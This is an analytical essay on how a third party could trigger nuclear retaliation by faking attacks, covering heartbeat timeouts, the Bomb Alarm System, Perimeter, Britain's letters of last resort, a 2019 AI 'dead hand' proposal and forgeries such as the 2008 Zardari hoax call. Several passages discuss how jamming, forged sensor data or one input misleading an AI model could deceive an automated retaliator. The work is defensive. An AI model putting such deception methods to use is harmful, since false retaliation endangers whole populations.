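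Six months earlier, in May 1961, someone had cut American military communications on purpose. Chiles writes that a group calling itself the American Republican Army dynamited three microwave towers in the West. The explosions interrupted SAC's alert network and briefly raised concern that Soviet saboteurs were preparing the way for an attack. Chiles does not suggest that the bombers wanted a war, but their sabotage came close to a catalytic attack without using a nuclear weapon or a forged message.

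### Why silence is ambiguous in principle

Better wiring would have prevented the 1961 alert, but it cannot remove all the ambiguity. Computer scientists often explain the difficulty with the two generals problem, which Jim Gray described in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978). Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by sending messengers across the valley, where the enemy may catch them.

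The first general sends a messenger with a plan to attack at dawn, but he can't rely on it yet because the messenger may not have got through. The second general receives the plan and sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, and if it didn't, the first general won't attack. When the first general confirms the confirmation, he doesn't know whether that message arrived either.

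No number of messages solves the problem. Suppose some procedure did guarantee a joint attack, and take the successful exchange with the fewest messages. Whoever sent the last message attacked without knowing whether it had arrived, so he would also have attacked if the enemy had caught the messenger. Since the procedure guarantees that the generals act together, the other general must also attack without that message. The exchange therefore works with one message fewer, which contradicts its being the shortest. The only exception is a procedure under which both generals attack without hearing from each other.

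Sending more messengers helps when their losses are independent. If each of ten has an even chance of getting through, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000. But an enemy who controls the valley can catch all ten, and a jammer can likewise block every message. To assure B that every copy had stood down, A's government would need a confirmation from each one, and C could stop those confirmations from arriving for as long as it could block the link.

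The difficulty arises even when no messages are lost. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of computers that must agree on a value over a network that delivers every message, but with delays of any length. A computer waiting for a message cannot tell whether the sender has stopped working or is just slow. The three proved that if even one computer may stop working, no procedure that avoids random choices can guarantee that the others will ever agree.

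Any heartbeat timeout, the period of silence after which a receiver treats the sender as dead, fails for the same reason. Suppose a copy's timeout is *T* minutes. In one case, A's government is destroyed just after sending a heartbeat. In the other, it is alive and its next heartbeat will take *T* + 1 minutes to arrive. For the first *T* minutes, the copy observes the same silence in both cases, so a rule based on silence alone must treat them alike. If the copy retaliates at *T*, it does so wrongly in the second case. A larger *T* only means that it takes a longer delay to cause the same error.

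*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) shows how computers can reach agreement even when they can't reliably tell a crashed computer from a slow one. Each computer keeps a list of the others it suspects have crashed, and can revise it. They can still agree if most of them keep working, every crashed computer eventually comes under suspicion, and the others eventually stop suspecting at least one working computer. In practice, a computer can lengthen its timeout whenever a suspect turns out to be alive. This works because a wrong suspicion does no lasting harm, but a retaliator that acts on one can't take back the strike.

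### How a jammer outlasts a timeout

Real links are more predictable than the networks in these proofs. If a line normally delivers a message within a second, a minute of silence means something is wrong, and the longer the silence lasts, the less likely it is that a minor fault caused it. Suppose faults interrupt a copy's link 100 times a year, for ten minutes on average, and the chance that an interruption lasts longer than *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/10). Suppose also that when C jams the link, A has a 1% chance each minute of finding and stopping the jammer.

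| Timeout | False triggers caused by faults | Chance that C can jam for long enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37 a year | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 5 a year | 74% |
| 1 hour | 1 in 4 years | 55% |
| 2 hours | 1 in about 1,600 years | 30% |

Lengthening the timeout from ten minutes to two hours cuts accidents by a factor of about 60,000 but C's chance of success by only a factor of three, because faults end at random while a jammer can keep going until the timeout runs out. The figures for faults are optimistic, since some faults last much longer than the average suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that in October 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off a launch centre in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour.

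The figures for jamming may also be optimistic. C could cut a cable once and leave, and A would have to find the break and repair it. According to Air Defense Command, fishing trawlers accidentally severed the radars' undersea cables.

A long silence can therefore be much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. Suppose again that a real attack comes on 1 watch in 10,000 and always cuts the link for good, and that faults cut it on 1% of quiet watches. After an hour of silence, nearly all of those faults would have been repaired, so the probability of a real attack would be about 80%. But if C also jams the link for at least an hour on 1 quiet watch in 1,000, the probability drops to about 9%.

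Digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message, would stop forged heartbeats but not jamming. They can even make jamming slightly easier, because a copy that accepts only valid signatures has to discard a damaged heartbeat. To block a heartbeat, C only needs to corrupt more of it than the copy's error correction can repair.

### The Bomb Alarm System

American engineers built a warning network, the Bomb Alarm System, that did not treat a dead line as a sign of attack. It monitored likely targets for the flash of a nuclear explosion. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, its purpose was to confirm whether weapons had gone off, which would help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake.

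Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) describes three sensors in a ring around each target, about 11 miles from the centre. Each looked for the double flash of a nuclear explosion, which is briefly bright, dims as the shock wave blocks the light, and then brightens again. Each sensor normally sent a constant tone down its line as a heartbeat. If it detected a double flash, it replaced that tone with two others, each lasting one second. The sensors were far enough away to finish sending the alarm before the blast reached them.

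A station at the other end of the line listened to the tone and reported to a control centre, which polled it every couple of minutes. The command posts saw one of three colours for each sensor: green if the normal tone was present, yellow if it was missing, and red if the alarm tones had arrived. A cut wire therefore showed as yellow, not red. Any station that went two and a half minutes without a poll sent a report unprompted. If a line broke, only the stations beyond the break sent these reports, so operators could tell roughly where it was. The three sensors around a target reported to three different control centres, so a problem at one centre could not cut off all three.

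The network also covered the radar stations at Thule and Clear. If the 1961 failure had happened again, a green light from Thule would have been good evidence that the station was intact, and a yellow light would at least have left that possibility open. It is unclear whether anyone could have consulted the network on the night of the original failure. NORAD's official history says the system became operational on 1 September 1962, but Wainstein and colleagues say the Air Force accepted it in February 1961.

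B could defeat the design by cutting the lines before attacking, since the lights would then stay yellow throughout. The engineers had made false alarms from broken lines less likely, but this meant the system might miss an attack that began with sabotage.

When a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in November 1965, Phillips writes, every affected sensor should have shown yellow, but circuit errors turned two of them red, as if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, although the armed forces apparently did not. Phillips implies that the two sensors were in the blackout area, but Chiles places the false detonations in Arizona and South Carolina, far outside it. The system depended on public power, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, so one failure could disturb many sensors at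 once. During the 1965 blackout, a retaliator that required both a loss of communications and a detonation signal might have received both.

### What would make silence informative to an AI copy

An isolated copy could learn something from how its link failed. Jamming usually raises the noise at a radio receiver, whereas a distant transmitter that goes off the air leaves only ordinary background noise. Air Defense Command records that engineers fitted each missile-warning site with a noise monitor as part of a hurried anti-jamming programme, which began a month after the 1961 alert. A copy with a similar device could often tell a jammed link from a dead one. But C could cut a cable instead, which makes no noise, and the sun can also produce radio noise.

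In May 1967 a solar storm interfered with American warning radars, and SAC officers had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the cause was natural or Soviet jamming to hide an attack, according to National Geographic. Delores Knipp, a space physicist who studied the episode, told CBS News that Air Force space-weather officers were trying to convince the chain of command that the sun was responsible while SAC was still readying more aircraft. The copy would need space-weather expertise on site and its own observations of the sun.

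Even proof of jamming would not show who was doing it. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could fool, black out or attack the warning radars, but that the United States could treat such interference as a possible sign of attack, so the enemy would lose the advantage of surprise. This argument works well if B is the only likely jammer, because it discourages B from jamming. But if C might also jam the radars, C could exploit the same rule to raise the alarm.

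The copy could also listen for signals that A's government doesn't control, such as civilian radio stations at home and abroad. An attack that destroyed the capital would probably take many local stations off the air, and foreign ones would report it. If they all carried on as usual, a fault or a jammer would be a much more likely cause of the missing heartbeat. To fake an attack, C would then have to silence dozens of stations or jam the copy's own antennas, which would be a single point of failure for all those broadcasts, like the relay station in Colorado.

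A separate observer is better still, provided it doesn't share a weakness with the links it checks. The aircraft over Greenland could report that Thule was intact without using the lines through Colorado. By 1968, Phillips writes, the Americans had three ways of learning what had happened there: direct communications, the Bomb Alarm System, and a bomber that could relay messages. On 21 January a fire broke out aboard the bomber, the crew bailed out, and it crashed seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. Phillips argues that a nuclear explosion near the base would have turned the bomb alarm red and cut off the other two channels, just as a successful Soviet attack would have. C could aim for the same effect by disabling the observer and cutting the lines at the same moment.

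Since C can also attack any extra source of evidence, it matters what the copy does while it is unsure. Power was able to send his bombers to the runway and bring them back. Wainstein and colleagues describe how bombers could also take off on an ambiguous warning and return if it proved false, which missiles cannot do. An isolated copy could prepare its weapons, try its backup channels and keep listening, but it could not launch anything that would need a message from A to call it back. If, like the Soviet Perimeter system, it never treated lost contact alone as enough reason to retaliate, C could not trigger it just by jamming the link. But B might then escape retaliation by also cutting the copy off from all other evidence.

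## Perimeter and other retaliators built to act alone

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, because its leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they gave any orders, leaving nobody with the authority to fire back. It is the closest system on the public record to an isolated retaliator made of machinery. NTI dates the approval of its development to 1974. David Hoffman, author of the Cold War arms race history *The Dead Hand*, wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Valery Yarynich, a colonel who specialised in communications, took on the job of perfecting it in 1984. It went on combat duty in 1985.

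The system was secret, and much of what outsiders know about it came from Yarynich. In the early 1990s he cautiously described it to Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, and he later talked to Hoffman and other journalists. Their accounts are therefore less independent than they look. However, Blair also interviewed other Russians who had designed or operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details.

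### How Perimeter worked

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the procedure from a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, first sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. After receiving it, the station could order a launch without further instructions.

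Instruments then monitored the station's link to the General Staff and were set to detect nearby nuclear explosions. If the link broke and the instruments detected explosions, the station would assemble a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carried transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes they would pass over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order to fire, and the missiles below could launch without their local crews. In the test, one command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and a missile in Kazakhstan launched on its signal and flew towards Kamchatka.

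### How much of it was automatic

In Blair's version, a small team at the station carries out some mechanical procedures, and the rest is automatic. Hoffman describes a handful of duty officers in spherical concrete bunkers, deep underground, who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. An account quoted on Daily Kos (2009) says three or four officers had a checklist for confirming that the leadership had switched the system on, that all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. According to the same account, the Soviets drew up plans for a version with no officers but decided it was too risky.

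Retired Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the system was automatic when John Hines interviewed them for a Pentagon study. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, told him in December 1992 that the system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Four days later General Andrian Danilevich, who helped write the General Staff's main work on strategy, said the military had rejected full automation because it could cause an accidental nuclear war (National Security Archive, *Cold War Interviews*). Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that the chief of the General Staff had turned it down. *Soviet Intentions* records that the chief did so on Korobushin's advice.

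Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, leave open whether the automatic version ever became fully operational. The version with a crew fits the evidence best. Blair's mechanical procedures could be the crew's part in the launch, and Surikov's rejected trigger could be the fully automatic design that the Soviets abandoned. Korobushin's claim is the hardest to reconcile with this version, but a general talking to a Pentagon contractor had some reason to make retaliation sound certain.

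Russia still maintains command rockets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) lists a unit at Yurya, recently upgraded to the new Sirena-M rocket, as a backup transmitter of launch codes. Pavel Podvig's blog Russian strategic nuclear forces (2022) noted a reported test of the Sirena-M in June 2022. According to Russian Defense Policy, Viktor Yesin, who commanded the rocket forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter works and has been improved, but that Russia would have few missiles left by the time it operated. These sources don't show what now triggers the rockets, since a command rocket can carry an order from either a living general or an isolated crew.

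### Which conditions a third party could fake

C would find the activation message hard to forge because it carried part of the unlock codes, but C could wait for the leaders to send it. Korobushin said they would do so only in a crisis, which can last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee defence official who took part in the same conversation, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. If the leaders had left Perimeter on throughout that period, the first condition would have been met for years.

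A false missile warning could also persuade leaders to switch Perimeter on. This may be better than the alternative, because a leader who trusts the system can respond to a doubtful warning by activating it and waiting, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Perimeter would then make the country harder to provoke through its early-warning radars, but C would have one fewer condition to meet to trigger the system.

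The loss of contact is the easiest condition for C to bring about, and it may also remove a waiting period that could have exposed the deception. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes Perimeter checking for surviving links to the General Staff after its sensors report an explosion. If a link still works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to the crew in the bunker without that wait.

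The explosion sensors are much harder to fool from outside. Korobushin described a trigger that required light, radioactivity and excess air pressure together, and other accounts add seismic shock. An earthquake can produce the shock but not the flash or the radiation, and it is hard to produce all of them without setting off a nuclear weapon. C would do better to corrupt the data on its way from the instruments to the bunker.

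The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on how the designers combined the sensors. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) summarises an interview in which Kataev seems to describe a looser rule, under which any one of a flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density would be enough. An earthquake might satisfy that rule. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was off except in a crisis. That makes an accident less likely, but an earthquake during a crisis could still cause one.

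C might then still need the crew to launch. They could refuse, but they would have little to judge by beyond their instruments and what they knew before they lost contact. Thompson points out that soldiers are trained to follow checklists. He asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button". The Soviet leadership therefore couldn't rely on the crew to recognize a deception, even though C couldn't be sure they would launch.

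C could avoid nearly all of this trouble by using a real bomb. If C hid one near the General Staff's headquarters and set it off during a crisis, the explosion would produce the flash, the shock, the radiation and the pressure wave, and might also cut communications. One event could therefore satisfy the conditions together. No account of Perimeter includes a condition about who carried out the attack.

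A single bomb might not have been enough to trigger Perimeter. Danilevich spoke of seismic activity that indicated a "massive hit", which one bomb would not produce, but Blair mentions only explosions in the vicinity. If Danilevich was right, Perimeter could have had the defence Cary had hoped for in 1962, when he argued that a small attack would not look like the work of a superpower.

### Three sensors and one weakness

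Suppose a retaliator has three sensors and C can fool each with a probability of 0.1. If the attempts are independent, C fools all three with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose the sensors share a weakness, such as a common power supply or a single data line, and C has a 0.05 chance of exploiting it and fooling them all together. If that fails, C can still try them one at a time, so the probability becomes

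0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about fifty times as high. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth sensor with the same flaw would reduce it only from 5.1% to 5.0%, and so would making each of the three twice as hard to fool. Cutting the chance of exploiting the shared weakness to 0.01 would reduce it to 1.1%.

The table compares three rules for combining the sensors. Its last row assumes that each sensor detects a real explosion 95% of the time.

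| What C does | Any one sensor is enough | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fool each sensor separately | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Also has a 5% chance of exploiting a shared weakness | 31% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Sets off a real bomb | 99.99% | 99.3% | 86% |

The strictest rule protects very well against separate forgeries but very little against a false flag, where better sensors only make the retaliator more likely to strike the wrong country. It would also miss 14% of B's real attacks, whereas the two-of-three rule would miss fewer than 1%.

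An AI copy might introduce a weakness shared by all its sensors. Its radar, seismometer and radiation detector could use separate power and cables, but if one model interprets all three, an input that misleads the model could defeat the purpose of separating them. A could have simple circuits count the detections before the model receives them, much as the Bomb Alarm System turned a double flash into a red light. Computer scientists have formally studied the larger problem of how to treat agreement among unreliable sources.

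### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

To avoid shared weaknesses in missile warning, the US military uses dual phenomenology, in which operators look for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars later detect the missile in flight. Larsen (2020) includes both kinds of sensor in an outline of the US nuclear command system.

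The combination works because natural causes of false alarms rarely affect both kinds of sensor. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a rocket plume to a satellite but gives no radar echo. Danilevich recalled false warnings from flocks of geese, which can show up on radar but do not give off the heat of a rocket engine. A forger would likewise have to fake both sets of data and make them agree on the time, place and number of launches.

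The Soviet Union also had both kinds of sensor (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Korobushin said its satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had established the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before impact. Waiting for confirmation therefore used up more than half the warning time. He thought the remaining time was enough, even if the leaders took over 10 minutes to decide, because an order took only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites.

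Russia may now find it harder to check radar alarms against satellite data. Russian strategic nuclear forces (2025) reported in March 2025 that the early-warning system seemed to have only three satellites left. In December, Podvig (2025) wrote that only one satellite appeared to be operational, apparently referring to the same system. With so few satellites, their failure to detect a launch in infrared is weak evidence that a radar alarm is false, so a forger might have to fool only the radars.

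Using both satellites and radar gives less protection if their data pass through the same computer, because an intruder there could make both show a false attack. But they do help identify the attacker in a way that Perimeter's sensors could not. A satellite can locate a launch, and radar can trace a missile's path back towards its origin, so a launch from B's missile fields would look different from one off B's coast. Neither can trace the origin of a smuggled bomb. An isolated copy would benefit only if it received the satellite and radar data directly, because the data normally pass through the headquarters it can no longer reach.

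### The captain and the sealed letter

The United States gave retaliatory authority to military commanders instead of building its own Perimeter. Blair wrote in 1993 that these commanders had traditionally had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. According to Blair (2014), Soviet leaders, with their tradition of centralised control, disliked delegating that much power to officers.

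Britain's prime minister makes the last decision on nuclear retaliation in advance, by letter, and may be dead when the letter is read. Each new prime minister writes one to the commanding officer of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Rear Admiral John Gower, formerly the defence ministry's senior official for nuclear policy, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the captain may open the letter only after concluding that a devastating strike may have hit Britain and then completing a long, multi-stage procedure. The missiles have no locks that need a code from outside, and the submarine carries all the information it needs to launch them.

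The government keeps the procedure secret, but writers have reported some of the checks. The crew uses several methods to listen for transmissions from different levels of the navy and the defence ministry, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. The crew then listens for new editions of *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. In *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie*, Bevins (1996) reports the historian Peter Hennessy as saying that the captain would open the letter only if the programme stayed off the air for a secret number of days. Arms Control Wonk (2007) calls the radio check one of the very last tests.

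C would find it much harder to defeat these checks than to fake a broken link to a bunker. It would have to silence a national broadcaster and naval transmitters on several frequencies, and keep them silent for days while engineers tried to restore them. Jamming the submarine's own receivers would be simpler if C knew where the submarine was, but its main protection is that its location is secret. The captain also has less reason to hurry than a crew in a bunker near Moscow. Gower writes that in peacetime the missiles are at several days' notice to fire.

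The checks could fail in two ways. B could destroy Britain and then broadcast a counterfeit *Today* to keep the letter in the safe. Old recordings would not fool a crew listening for new editions, but voice cloning makes new editions easier to fake than they were in 1996. Alternatively, C could destroy Britain with hidden bombs. Every reported check would then correctly show that the country had been destroyed, but none would show who was responsible, and a letter written before the war could hardly name the culprit. The delay may help again here, because it would give foreign broadcasters several days to report what had happened.

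C also doesn't know what the letter orders. Hennessy's source, a veteran nuclear planner, said it could contain one of four instructions, so even a perfect deception might end with the captain taking the submarine to a friendly country. Gower argues that this uncertainty is enough to deter B, which cannot rule out retaliation. It also hinders C, whose plan depends on retaliation that may not come.

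Yarynich thought the Soviet Union had been foolish to keep Perimeter secret, because it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. But publishing the exact conditions that triggered it would have shown C what to fake. Britain compromises by disclosing that the letters exist but keeping their contents and the length of the wait secret. An AI retaliator would need more secrecy, because if C obtained a copy of the model, it could rehearse a deception on it thousands of times, which it cannot do with a submarine captain.

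### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) wanted a system that would act much sooner than Perimeter. They wrote that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time, perhaps six minutes at most, to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out.

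Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, saw "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's system and the Soviet one, but the differences matter more to a third party. As Lowther and McGiffin pointed out, their system would assess the incoming threat and determine the response itself. It would also act on warning, before any explosion and without waiting for contact with the president to fail. A false warning could therefore be enough to trigger it, without cut communications or an explosion.

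The essay barely discusses deliberate deception. It mentions misinformation mainly as something that could paralyse human leaders after an attack. It does admit that AI has failed many times and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. It presents the proposal as one option among several and describes the shrinking time for a decision as the main concern.

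Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied the following month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He disputed the premise, noting that Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more time. He also objected that an adversary has every incentive to flood sensors with false data before a crisis, and that the sensors and the networks that carry their data are vulnerable once fighting starts. He argued that a nuclear command system under attack, unlike a Go player who always knows where the pieces are, could not be sure that its picture of the world was real.

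O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle ambiguous data as well as a person. That doubt is weaker now, since AI systems interpret conflicting evidence far better than they did in 2019. But a better system that receives only forged data may just reach the wrong conclusion faster. Better analysis also doesn't remove another dilemma O'Brien identified. If designers make the system tolerant enough to disregard suspicious data and lost feeds, it may delay in a real attack just as people would, and then it has no advantage over them.

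He preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air, and perhaps letters of last resort for American submarines. These resemble the first alternative that Lowther and McGiffin listed, a force able to survive a first strike and then respond. They objected that it meant accepting the deaths of many Americans, and possibly of the leadership, before any response. Their other two alternatives were to strike first on evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack, or to station missiles close enough to leave the enemy equally little time. Of the three, only the survivable force makes C's task harder, because it can wait before responding. Under a policy of striking first, C would need to fake only the preparations for an attack, and missiles close to B would leave B less time to discover that its own warning was false.

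## Forged statements: a hoax call to Pakistan's president and a false tweet that moved markets

Perimeter and the American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed both relied on sensors, and fooling several kinds of sensor at once takes skill. But forging a statement may take only a telephone or a stolen password. In 2008 a hoax caller reached the president of Pakistan, and in 2013 hackers published a false report under the name of a major news agency. Both forgeries had large effects before anyone exposed them, and the effects wore off for different reasons.

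### A threat by telephone

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began attacking hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai. They killed about 170 people over three days. Late on 28 November, with one hotel still under siege, a man phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which first reported the call a week later, the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those behind the attacks.

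Pakistan's procedure for such calls required staff to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the country's diplomatic mission and then ring back. Dawn reports that senior presidential staff skipped all of this because of the tension over Mumbai. These checks would probably have exposed the hoax, and staff dropped them during a crisis that made a forged threat dangerous.

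The prime minister hurried back to Islamabad from Lahore, and the air force chief's plane flew to Delhi to collect Pakistan's visiting foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi. The air force went to its highest alert, and by Saturday morning its fighters were flying patrols with live ammunition. One security official raised the possibility of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat with knowledge of the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true.

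Pakistani officials also telephoned Washington and other capitals. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, tried to call Mukherjee but could not reach him at first. She wrote in her memoir, quoted in *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012), that she began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When they finally spoke, Mukherjee denied making the call and asked whether he would be away from Delhi if a war were about to start. The alarm had subsided by late Saturday evening.

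The same man apparently also tried to reach President Bush. Nayak and Krepon, who interviewed American officials, write that he called the White House switchboard, where staff found the call suspicious and did not put it through. A State Department official thought he might also have been the impostor whom Rice's operations centre screened out. The forgery failed wherever staff followed their procedure, although the American staff had less reason to hurry than Zardari's because Washington was not under threat of attack.

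It is uncertain how close the call came to starting a war. American officials worried that Pakistan might attack to pre-empt an Indian strike that was not coming. But most of the people Nayak and Krepon interviewed considered the Mumbai crisis less dangerous than the India–Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–02, and Indian leaders did not want to risk an open-ended war.

### Who made the call

Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, said officials had verified the call and that the caller ID showed an official number at India's foreign ministry (Dawn, 2008). Dawn noted that she avoided saying whether the caller was Mukherjee. India told the Americans that nobody had called from the ministry's numbers, and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. Even a genuine number would have identified only the telephone line, not the caller.

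An Indian foreign ministry official wrongly told American diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had called Zardari, according to US Embassy New Delhi's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a cable to Washington. India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and on 3 December the official gave a new account that matched his. The embassy suspected an honest mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared talking points in case Zardari called, and the official had probably inferred that the two had spoken. Someone checking the threat with her on 1 December would have received a false confirmation from a real official in the right ministry.

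A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. He first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be the president of Pakistan. Indian officials began to check this and told him the minister would get back to him. He then rang Zardari, posing as Mukherjee, and also rang the head of Pakistan's army.

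The investigators concluded that the call from the Indian ministry, whose number Pakistan treated as proof of the threat, was India's attempt to verify the first hoax, a different forgery. If they were right, Sheikh attempted something close to Johnson's double-sided attack by posing to each government as a leader of the other.

Some evidence supports this account. A prisons official confirmed that searches had found phones and SIM cards in Sheikh's possession. The Long War Journal's *Omar Saeed Sheikh plots assassination from Pakistani jail* (2008) had already reported that he called the former president, Pervez Musharraf, from prison that November and threatened his life. But the investigators were anonymous, and the army's spokesman said he found the story unbelievable. Some senior diplomats and intelligence officials had earlier blamed someone inside the Indian ministry.

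A real phone call between Mukherjee and Qureshi that same evening may have contributed to the alarm. According to Rice's memoir, as quoted by NDTV, Mukherjee told her that Qureshi had misunderstood his stern remark that Pakistan was leaving India no choice but to go to war. Yet Indian officials told the American embassy that Mukherjee had made no threats, and Qureshi reportedly agreed. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee did not mention a misunderstanding and blamed people in Pakistan who wanted to divert attention from the Mumbai attacks.

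Zardari remained unconvinced by Mukherjee's denial. In Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011), the Indian television presenter Karan Thapar recalls passing it on at the request of India's envoy in Islamabad. Zardari chuckled and said the call had not been a hoax, because his staff had noted the number, but he also called the matter "a closed chapter". Pakistan could stand down without agreeing on who had called, because by then it had more evidence than the denial. India had not attacked, and its foreign secretary had told the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising", according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The Americans were also comparing what each government told them with the movements of its forces.

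### A market that fell for two minutes

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a major global news agency, and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Americans were already on edge because two bombs had killed three people at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier. The table combines times from ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), Silverstein's *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (2013), the Associated Press (2013) and the radio station WYSU (2013).

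| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The false tweet appears |
| 1:08 to 1:10 | The Dow Jones industrial average falls from 14,697 to 14,549, about 1% |
| 1:12 | AP announces that the report is false and that someone has hacked its account |
| 1:13 | The Dow has rebounded |
| About 1:22 | Twitter suspends the account, after roughly 4,000 retweets |
| 1:45 | The Dow is more than 120 points above the previous day's close |

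The fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index. Oil prices dipped, and traders moved money into US government bonds. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility.

The false report never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Traders who subscribed to the wire could have checked it, and some may have. The report's absence would have been a strong hint that the tweet was false. The market reached its low two minutes before AP's announcement, so some buyers had probably found a reason to doubt the report or thought prices had fallen too far.

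Many accounts blame trading algorithms that scan the news and sell within a fraction of a second. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* says the algorithms worked as their designers intended, but that outsiders don't know exactly how they work. Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, argue that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to establish what caused what. Two minutes is also long enough for a person to read a headline and sell. Automated trading very likely made the fall faster, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the selling was automated.

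A similar error occurred in April 2025 without hacking. A pseudonymous Twitter user posted that the Trump administration was preparing to suspend its tariffs for 90 days. CNBC and Reuters repeated the claim, and share values rose by trillions of dollars within minutes, according to Mondaq. The White House denied it, both outlets issued corrections, and the rally ended. A trader or algorithm that waited for three sources would have found them, but all three traced back to one unverified post. Scharnowski (2026) writes that high-speed traders increasingly look beyond established news sources, which gives a forger more places to plant a story.

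### Calling back and taking back

Both forgeries came through a channel the victims trusted, at a moment when the news seemed plausible. In Pakistan, people checked with the supposed speaker before doing anything irreversible. In New York, many traders sold before checking, but the market could recover once the truth came out. Even so, a trader who sold at 1:10 and bought back at 1:13 still lost money.

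Calling back works especially well against a forged threat, because someone who makes a real threat wants it to be believed and so has little reason to deny it an hour later. Suppose Zardari thought the call was equally likely to be real or fake, and that a minister who had made such a threat would deny it only 5% of the time, while one who hadn't would always deny it. A denial would then cut the probability that the call was real from 50% to about 5%.

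A denial is much weaker evidence after an attack, because a guilty rival would also have reason to deny responsibility to avoid retaliation. If a guilty rival would do so 95% of the time, a denial would reduce the probability of guilt only from 50% to 49%. A retaliator would need other evidence, such as the position of the rival's forces or a report from a government that both sides trust.

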